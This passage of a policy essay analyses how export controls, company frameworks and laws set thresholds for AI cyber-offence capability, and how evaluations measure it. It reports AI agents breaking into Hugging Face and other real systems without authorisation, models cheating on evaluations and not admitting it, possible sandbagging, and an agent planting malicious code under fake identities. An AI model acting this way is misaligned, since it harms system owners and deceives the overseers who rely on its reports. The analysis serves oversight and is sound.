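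4D004 probably covers the fine-tuned model for the same reason it covers an automatic exploit generator. The entry also includes software "modified" for the listed purposes, and the company fine-tuned the model to produce exploits, some of which are intrusion software. If the company had fine-tuned it only to find flaws and write patches, the entry would not apply, because the model would not be for generating intrusion software.

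Some covered sales don't need a licence application. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a law firm's guide to the 2022 rule, explains that the entries require a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. License Exception ACE applies to a private buyer in Germany, provided the seller has no reason to know that someone will use the software on systems without permission.

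**The harness** is the easiest case, because directing implants is command and control. If the implants hide from antivirus software and copy data, they are intrusion software, and 4D004 covers the harness that directs them, whether a person or a model chooses the orders. ACE again lets the company ship without applying for a license. 4D004 would not cover a harness that only reads files and runs tests.

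BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) classify a program that lands on a victim's machine and also directs other intrusion software as intrusion software itself, which the list does not control. An attacker's agent could in future work this way, with a small model and its harness planted on one compromised machine and directing implants on others. On BIS's reading, such an agent would seem to fall outside 4D004, while the same harness running in the tester's office would not. BIS did not write this answer with AI agents in mind, so it might well decide differently if asked.

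BIS says that 4D004 does not cover unpublished, working exploits. Whether a person or an agent wrote them, they are "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to export law but not on the control list. Such items usually need a licence only for embargoed countries or prohibited users. Exploits made for military attacks may fall under the separate rules on arms.

However, an agent that produces an exploit usually also leaves an account of what it tried and why the exploit worked. 4E001.c covers that account if it is unpublished and contains instructions for developing intrusion software. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would apply if the German firm passed the account to the people who fix the flaw. Akin Gump's broad list of such people includes network administrators, product developers and bug bounty organisers. The exclusion would not apply if the firm kept the account to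 train its own testers, although ACE would probably allow that too.

| File | On the control list? | What decides it | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Probably not | "Specially designed"; "necessary" | Inference, weaker for 4E001.c |
| Fine-tuned model | Probably, under 4D004 | "Modified"; "generation" | Inference |
| Harness that directs implants | Yes, under 4D004 | "Command and control" | Wording of the entry |
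| Exploit | No | Intrusion software itself is uncontrolled | BIS's published answer |
| Agent's account of the exploit | Yes, under 4E001.c, unless sent to someone responsible for a fix | "Technology"; the disclosure exclusion | BIS's answer on unpublished know-how, extended to agents by inference |

If the company published all the files for anyone to download, the exclusion for published items would take them outside export law, including the fine-tuned model and the harness. If the company instead kept the files on its own servers and let the German firm log in, the advisory opinions suggest that it would not be exporting the software. Only the agent's written account would still need checking.

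The entries don't use capability as a criterion. They cover even a crude tool for directing implants, but probably not the best general-purpose hacking system. They would have given officials little basis for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which may be why those officials used other powers. The entries restrict defenders fairly little, mostly because of ACE.

### Exploits made on demand

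The negotiators of 2013 left exploits uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging samples. AI agents strengthen the case for that choice. Attackers once had to buy an exploit or spend weeks writing one, which left some chance of interrupting a sale. An attacker whose agent can write an exploit for a particular server when it gets there doesn't need to buy one. A control on sending exploits would then mainly affect the people who still had to send them, such as researchers reporting flaws to vendors.

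A company that hosts a model can also control outputs by blocking an exploit before the user sees it. This restricts the company's service but leaves researchers free to exchange exploits they already have.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Controlling conduct burdens defenders least. Most countries already punish unauthorised access to computers, and these laws pose little risk to a penetration tester with a signed contract. They apply equally to an attacker who uses a frontier model, an old hacking tool or a guessed password, so nobody has to revise them when a new model comes out. But they work only after the damage is done, and only against people the police can identify and reach. As far as is publicly known, nobody has arrested any members of the group that Dream blames for the firewall attacks.

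ACE is meant to apply earlier, based on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't escape the restriction simply by asking no questions. The 2022 Federal Register notice confirms that "reason to know" has the same meaning.

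All these rules assume that somebody intends the intrusion, but an AI agent can break in without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks an agent to finish a piece of research that requires a file behind a login page. The agent finds a password in an old configuration file and uses it to finish the task, though the user never thought about the login page. In July 2026, something broadly similar happened on a larger scale when AI agents that nobody had asked to break in got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

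The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. That wording is hard to apply to a user who asked for something harmless, or to a developer who learned of the intrusion afterwards. ACE has a similar gap, because it depends on what the exporter knew at the time of export, and an agent may choose its route weeks later. Screening users for bad intentions would not have helped either, since the users in such cases may have none.

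After a few such incidents, a developer might have reason to know that its agents sometimes break into systems, but stretching a rule about knowledge that far would make every sale of a capable agent suspect. It would be simpler to require the people who run an agent, whatever their intent, to limit which systems it can reach, record what it does, and promptly tell a system's owner if the agent gets in without permission. This duty would affect penetration-testing firms more than most, because their agents have real attack tools and are often restricted only by a list of permitted addresses in a contract. Careful firms already enforce that list in the harness, so the agent cannot override it.

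## Writing the capability threshold

A rule that applies only to some models or agents needs a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions begin. Most existing wording for cyber thresholds comes from AI companies' voluntary safety policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws built on these policies, so weak company wording can end up in law.

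### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches one of them, High, when it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have taken reasonable steps to protect them from attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The framework introduces these two ways with the word "including", so the list may not be complete.

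A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With tools and without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level.

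In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking puzzles, had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. It gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Calif and Wiz used on PHP.

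On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models.

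On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI did accept real delays, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. But development did not stop at Critical in the way a reader of the 2025 text might have expected. OpenAI decided both when Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were sufficient, so the halt could be over by the time it declared that Astra had crossed. A law that copied this wording would need to give at least one of those decisions to someone else.

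The published evidence also shows how much the threshold's wording leaves open to interpretation. In expert-led tests, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it found and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about. These are very serious abilities, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", and the examples come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence about other systems, or it may have inferred that an agent able to do this could do the same elsewhere. That inference would be sensible, but the wording doesn't specify whether it is enough to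 meet the threshold.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. An earlier version described a cyber capability, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected this wording and other companies' thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, but found no risk level attached to it.

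Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so even Mythos 5 has not crossed one. Anthropic still restricts cyber use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. A separate document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, does cover cyber attacks and sorts models into tiers. Restrictions can protect people just as well without a threshold in the main policy, but outsiders have a harder time telling what would cause Anthropic to tighten or lift them.

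A model reaches the cyber threshold in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework if it gives "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The one-sentence threshold doesn't specify the attacker's skill, the target's defences or how much of the work the model does alone, all of which testers would have to settle before they could begin.

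### What the laws define

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, adapts the code's description of this risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they could do. The code does not prescribe a cyber threshold, so developers write their own tiers, including at least one above what their models can currently do.

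California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is more precise about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For cyber, the incident must involve the model carrying out an attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Large developers must define their own thresholds for abilities that could pose such a risk. New York's legislature passed a similar test in the RAISE Act in 2025, with 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50. The governor signed the act after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

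California's wording on oversight could exclude many attacks, because a group could avoid the cyber part of the definition by supervising its agent properly. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved some steps. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to "meaningful" oversight. If it does, a similar attack that caused $2 billion in damage would fall outside the cyber part of the definition.

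The laws therefore leave most of the threshold to the companies, whose wording was the starting point for the laws.

### Taking a threshold apart

Jackson and colleagues break the companies' thresholds into recurring elements, most of which a drafter can sort into six parts. For each part, at least one company or law has wording that is closer to being testable. The examples include thresholds from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Magic.

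| Part | Looser wording | Wording closer to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | A "low-skilled actor" (Microsoft) | Someone with undergraduate-level understanding of cyber attacks (Amazon) |
| Target's defences | "Reasonably hardened" (OpenAI) | A company network with every patch installed and multi-factor login (Meta) |
| Autonomy | "No meaningful human oversight" (SB 53) | No human intervention (OpenAI) |
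| Novelty | "Novel strategies" (OpenAI) | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find (Meta) |
| Scale | "Many" systems (OpenAI) | A tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days (Magic) |
| Severity | "Severe scale" (Google DeepMind) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (SB 53) |

Autonomy and target defences are the easiest to test. A tester can build a fully patched network, start the agent and count how often a person has to step in. Novelty can be tested up to a point, by checking whether anyone had reported a flaw before the agent found it. Testing skill is slow and expensive because it requires volunteers of the right level.

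Severity, however, can't be tested before release. A test can show that an agent takes control of a server, but the number of people hurt depends on what that server runs and how quickly its owner reacts. A developer has to guess which abilities would lead to a given amount of damage in dollars, however exact the figure looks. The figures also vary widely. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would exceed California's figure but fall far short of OpenAI's.

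Drafters who focus on novelty can also overlook attacks that need nothing new. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month, stealing data and demanding up to $500,000. Jackson and colleagues' account doesn't suggest that the campaign needed a zero-day. The firewall attacks of October 2026 used a PHP flaw that others had found. The first condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold wouldn't cover an agent that could carry out only attacks like these, although the High threshold might. Jackson and colleagues recommend monitoring the elements separately and linking each to several kinds of attack, so that the threshold doesn't depend on predicting the right scenario.

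METR's template gives a concrete example of a threshold. The tier begins when a model can, with 50 per cent reliability, solve offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR presents this as an illustration and does not endorse it as sufficient. One weakness is that 50 per cent reliability sounds safer than it is. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who can make five has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Another weakness is that the threshold accounts for the length of a task but not for whether defenders are watching the target.

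A clause that used the testable parts might cover an agent that, with standard tools and no human help after the start, takes control of at least five of ten widely used, fully patched server programs for less than a stated cost. The numbers would be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but a developer and a regulator could run the same test and agree on the result.

The existing texts, by contrast, repeatedly use the words "significantly", "meaningful", "material" and "sufficient". Jackson and colleagues object that such words invite subjective interpretation and let the threshold move as models improve. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

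These words are as vague as "defeat" and "standard" were in the 2013 export controls, but a company that writes its own threshold also decides what it means, so the vagueness mostly gives the company freedom. In 2013, researchers had to guess how an official would read the text, and acting on a wrong guess could be a crime. If a legislature copied the same words into a licensing law, officials would gain the freedom to interpret them, and developers would have to guess how they would do so.

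### Ability alone, or added risk

If a new model can write reliable exploits for patched web servers, as two older models already can, a rule based on capability covers it. A rule based on added risk, which Hoefer calls the incremental-risk approach, covers the new model only if it materially expands what attackers can already do.

The argument for basing the threshold on added risk is that restricting a model takes a tool away from defenders but denies attackers little if they have others. The signatories of the June 2026 letter made this argument for Fable 5. Anthropic's current policy applies related reasoning to the company itself. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever competitors did. It dropped that approach because, if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

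Hoefer finds the opposite case "harder to dismiss than its critics admit", because the spread of an ability is irreversible. Small increases in capability can also compound. If each new model made attackers 10 per cent more productive than the last, no single release would look significant, but after ten releases attackers would be about 2.6 times as productive. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models only with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the start.

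A rule based on capability is much easier to apply than one based on added risk. The regulator needs good tests of one model, with its safeguards removed and capable tools attached. To judge added risk, it must also know what attackers can do with everything else, including open and foreign models, and measure the difference. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity to do this at the frontier, and expects the capability rule to be adopted for that reason, whether or not it is the right one.

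The risk a model adds also changes with time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic used the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic reasoned that a model able to find Log4Shell before its disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but that finding it now gives them none, because scanners and existing models can already do so. A finding of added risk therefore needs a date and repeated checks.

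Developers can stop the baseline from moving by tying it to a fixed date. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic similarly suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date solves the problem of small steps, but each year a 2021 baseline falls further behind what real attackers can do. By now almost any strong agent would exceed it, which makes the test nearly equivalent to a capability threshold.

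The choice may be easier if it depends on what the rule does. Testing a model, protecting its weights from theft and reporting incidents put little burden on defenders, so ability alone is a reasonable trigger for those duties. Cutting off access harms defenders much more, so a government should have to show added risk to do it, perhaps after a short emergency restriction. Under such a rule, Fable 5 would have needed testing because of what it could do. To keep it switched off, Commerce would have had to show that Fable let attackers do things that GPT-5.5 and the other models on the signatories' list did not.

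### Setting the line by estimated risk

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to depend on the probability of harm, which would take into account safeguards and attackers' behaviour as well as the model's ability. They propose calculating this probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which ones influence which. Each node has a set of possible states, each with a probability. If an arrow leads into a node, that node's probabilities depend on the state of the node the arrow comes from.

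To build a network, modellers break a threshold into variables, such as the quality of the attack code that a model writes. They estimate the probabilities from test results, attempts to break the safeguards, records of past attacks, academic research and expert opinion. When new evidence arrives, software updates the probabilities of every connected variable. Jackson and colleagues apply this method to phishing. A smaller example about attacks on servers, with invented numbers, shows how the arithmetic works.

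1. Experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can write dependable exploits for patched servers.
2. They put the chance that attackers get past its safeguards at 20 per cent.
3. They estimate the chance of a severe attack on servers in the next year. It is 1 per cent if the model lacks the ability. If the model has it, the chance is 2 per cent while the safeguards hold (someone might steal the model) and 10 per cent if they fail.

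If the model has the ability, the risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. Since the experts aren't sure it does, the overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3.6%, or about 1.8%.

The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability and 20% of models without it would pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. The overall risk rises to 2.7%. If the regulator has set the line at 2.5%, the model is now over it. If the developer improves the safeguards so that attackers have only a 5% chance of getting past them, the risk falls to 1.9% and the model is back under the line.

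A simple capability threshold can't do this. It would treat the model the same way before and after the developer fixed the safeguards.

But the result depends heavily on guesses. If the experts had started at 15% instead of 30%, the same test result would have given a risk of 2.2%, and the developer would not have had to change anything. The example also assumes that the chance of defeating the safeguards does not depend on the model's ability, although attackers would probably try harder with a better model. A modeller could add an arrow for this, but only if they notice that it is missing.

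Modellers who use expert opinion must also decide how much weight to give it. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each estimate by the expert's confidence, as though it came from a certain number of past observations. Suppose an expert puts the probability of an event at 30 per cent, and the modeller treats this as 3 cases out of 10. If the event then happens in 8 of the next 10 real cases, the estimate rises to 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. Had the modeller treated the same opinion as 27 cases out of 90, the estimate would rise only to 35 per cent. A confident expert's opinion can therefore outweigh a good deal of evidence, and data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce.

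The network in the example also includes only harm. Defenders might use the same AI model to patch the servers first, which would lower the risk. A modeller could include this effect, but a regulator who left it out would get a precise-looking number biased against defensive use.

Jackson and colleagues criticise existing thresholds as strict yes-or-no cut-offs. But a legal rule based on risk still needs a cut-off, such as the 2.5% in the example, because a model either needs a licence or it doesn't, and no calculation can choose that figure. For now, the method seems more useful for explaining a decision than for triggering one automatically. If officials published the network with their decision, critics could see which assumption they disagreed with and how much it mattered.

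### Compute as a screen

All these tests take time, so a government needs a quick way to decide which models to test. The usual measure is training compute, counted in operations as in the AI Diffusion Rule. De Mooy notes that the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, while an earlier federal threshold and a 2026 bill in Congress use 10²⁶. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. Training compute is known in advance, and these thresholds are hard to reach without a lot of expensive hardware.

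Compute is a poor way to define danger, as the Diffusion Rule showed. De Mooy adds that developers can plan their training to stay just under the limit, and that the limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is far below the American limit and barely above the European one, and a year later it would be below both.

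Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This spares small companies the cost of compliance. But a company that spent $900 million a year on AI research and development and earned $400 million from AI would be exempt, however good its models were at hacking. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense. It also proposes that a government agency review the criteria every year.

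De Mooy would use any such figure only as a public screen to determine who faces the classified tests. The screen could use compute or types of capability, and a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will need a review. De Mooy would also have officials watch for major changes after training, consider the developer's release plans and how widely people will use the model, collect incident reports, and update the criteria as the technology changes.

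This division of labour is sound, because if the screen includes a harmless model, the developer only loses some time on a test, while a dangerous model that it leaves out is never tested. The screen should therefore err towards including models, and it needs a second criterion to catch those below the compute figure. Further training aimed at hacking would be an obvious one, and a developer would know when it was doing this.

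The classified part is harder to accept as it stands. Developers know from the public screen that they will face a test, but they don't know what result would lead to a restriction, and that matters more to anyone planning a release. Officials could describe the threshold as specifically as in the server example, publish the success rate that counts as crossing it, and keep secret only which programs and flaws the test uses. A developer could then build a similar test and roughly estimate its result in advance.

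The screen still covers only the model, not its harness. De Mooy argues that reviews should eventually cover systems of interacting agents, including their tools, data and permissions, and hold whoever assembles the system accountable along with the developer who trained the model. Compute can't be used to screen for harness improvements, because they require no training.

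## Measuring whether an agent crosses the threshold

A clause about taking control of patched servers is useful only if a regulator can test whether an agent can do this and trust the result. AI companies, universities and governments all run such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government and gets early access to some of them. The tests range from puzzles with a known answer to attacks on whole simulated networks. The more realistic tests take longer and cost more, so testers repeat them less often, which makes a clear pass or fail harder to get.

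### Security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Scoring is automatic because the string is either right or wrong. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. A year earlier, no model could complete a puzzle at that level.

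AISI also estimates how long its puzzles would take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of tasks the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. It would therefore have exceeded METR's illustrative threshold of 50 per cent reliability on eight-hour tasks, although six puzzles are weak evidence.

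A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's puzzles are nearly saturated. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates these task lengths, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a figure. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview also essentially saturated Cybench, a public set of 40 competition puzzles.

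### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Other tests start from real flaws that developers have already fixed. In CyberGym, the agent reads a description of one of 1,507 such flaws and writes an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, leaves CyberGym out because the company's models had saturated it.

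Its replacements test whether the agent can turn a crash into control of the program. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the flaw to running the attacker's own code. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on each flaw ten times, and it produced a full exploit in 222 of the 410 runs.

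Scoring the steps separately gives regulators some warning before a model can achieve full control. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. A pass-or-fail test would have given Kimi K3 zero, but scored by steps it received 32 per cent, ahead of the best open-weight model of the month before.

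Wang and colleagues' *ExploitGym* (2026) covers about 900 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent must use each flaw to run code it has no permission to run, and prove it has done so by reading a secret. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws can be exploited in this way in the default set-up. A perfect agent might therefore score about 65 per cent, in which case no model could cross a threshold set at 70 per cent.

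Models are also nearing the maximum score on these newer tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials.

### New flaws in real software

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test takes its name from a Google project that continually feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs. The agent gets a fully patched program and a starting point for feeding it inputs, with no clue to where a flaw might be. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A crash scores 0.2, and taking over the program's execution scores 1.0. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7 per cent of trials and scored 1.0 on 17 targets. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,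 Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its successor, released in November, is better at finding flaws.

The number of flaws an agent finds in the field depends heavily on how many are left to find, even though counting them looks like the most realistic measure. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that other AI tools had already checked. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI cautions that some of this rise may come from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work.

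Such counts also make a poor legal threshold because maintainers fix flaws over time, so two models evaluated a few months apart are tested on different software.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network with a planned route for the attacker. AISI's *The Last Ones* has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed AISI's second range in three of ten. By August, one publicly released model had finished *The Last Ones* in seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished it once.

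AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside. AISI does not claim more than this because the test range has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add active defences. Outsiders can rerun such experiments with *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an openly available set of ranges.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026) is an index from Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services. It tests 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws in compiled programs and on a seven-stage attack against a live corporate network, then averages the two scores. In the first round, Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, averaging 80. Four models took over the system that manages the network's accounts, though the firm credits only one with completing the whole attack. The firm has since tested newer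 models and revised its rankings.

Booz Allen's report also urges the United States to speed up its use of AI for attack and defence, which is work the firm could be paid to do, but its finding about the strongest model is consistent with AISI's. The firm scored models from the network's logs, which is sounder than relying on a model's account of what it did. The index, which averages two scores, is less useful. A model that scores 100 on one and 0 on the other gets the same index as a model that scores 50 on both, though the two models would need different safeguards.

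### People with and without AI

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on uplift, or how much the agent would help a person, which can't be measured by testing the agent alone. A direct test would randomly assign volunteers to attack the same practice targets with or without the agent, then compare the two groups' success rates.

These trials need about 80 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 40 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The volunteers all need similar skills and perhaps a day or more to spare. The organisers also have to decide which tools the group without the agent can use. The trial measures added risk if that group can use last year's models, but something closer to the agent's total ability if it can use only a search engine.

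In early 2026 AISI announced a cheaper approach for measuring how text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Whether an agent needs a trial depends on how much it can do alone. If an agent completes an attack without help six times out of ten, a beginner who can start the agent has roughly the same chance of success. A trial would reveal more about an agent like Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of *The Last Ones* on average, because a person might be able to supply the step it was missing.

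### What moves a score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven benchmarks, including 71 of AISI's puzzles and *The Last Ones*, and found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially on the cyber tests. Newer models usually scored higher when the budget was large, so a low limit can hide both a model's ability and the progress between models. The paper recommends that testers publish a curve of scores against tokens. A legal threshold would at least have to name a budget, and it should be a generous one. At the prices listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

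Results also depend on what testers tell the agent and which protections they switch on. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the agent learned whether it had completed the task. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether a server has obeyed a command. Anthropic raised Mythos 5.1's average on ExploitBench from 11.8 steps to 12.6 by prompting it to continue whenever it gave up early. ExploitGym can run with standard protections on or off. The Firefox test omits the browser's sandbox, so an exploit that succeeds there would not be enough to take over somebody's computer.

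The harness can raise scores too. AISI uses a simple one and says this understates what models can do. Booz Allen claims specialised attack harnesses "can dramatically amplify" a model's abilities. The firm has an interest in this claim, but the logic is sound, because an agent that fails in a basic harness may still succeed in an attacker's better one.

Safeguards can make the same weights perform differently on cyber tasks. CAISI and AISI switched off the safeguards on American closed models to measure the models' full ability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, but Fable's classifiers block most cyber work and usually hand it to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A rule based on capability would treat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 alike, while one based on added risk would treat Fable 5.1 as no more dangerous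 than Opus 4.8 as long as the safeguards held.

Agents sometimes get a high score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing results. For ExploitGym, an AI judge checks that the agent used the intended flaw, but this check was weak in Anthropic's runs because the model taking the test was also the judge.

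A model that believes it is being tested could score too low or too high. It might hold back to look safe. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of this, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model might also go further than it otherwise would because it thinks the targets are imaginary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and the models broke into real systems.

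In July 2026, AISI deliberately left internet access on to make its tests realistic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to get it approved. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, so a failing score would have reflected the testers' error. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, which will make some tests safer but slightly less realistic.

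### What ten attempts can show

Suppose an agent attacks a cyber range ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.26. So the tester can rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, ruling out rates above 5 per cent takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes 299.

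The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one success.

| True success rate | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |
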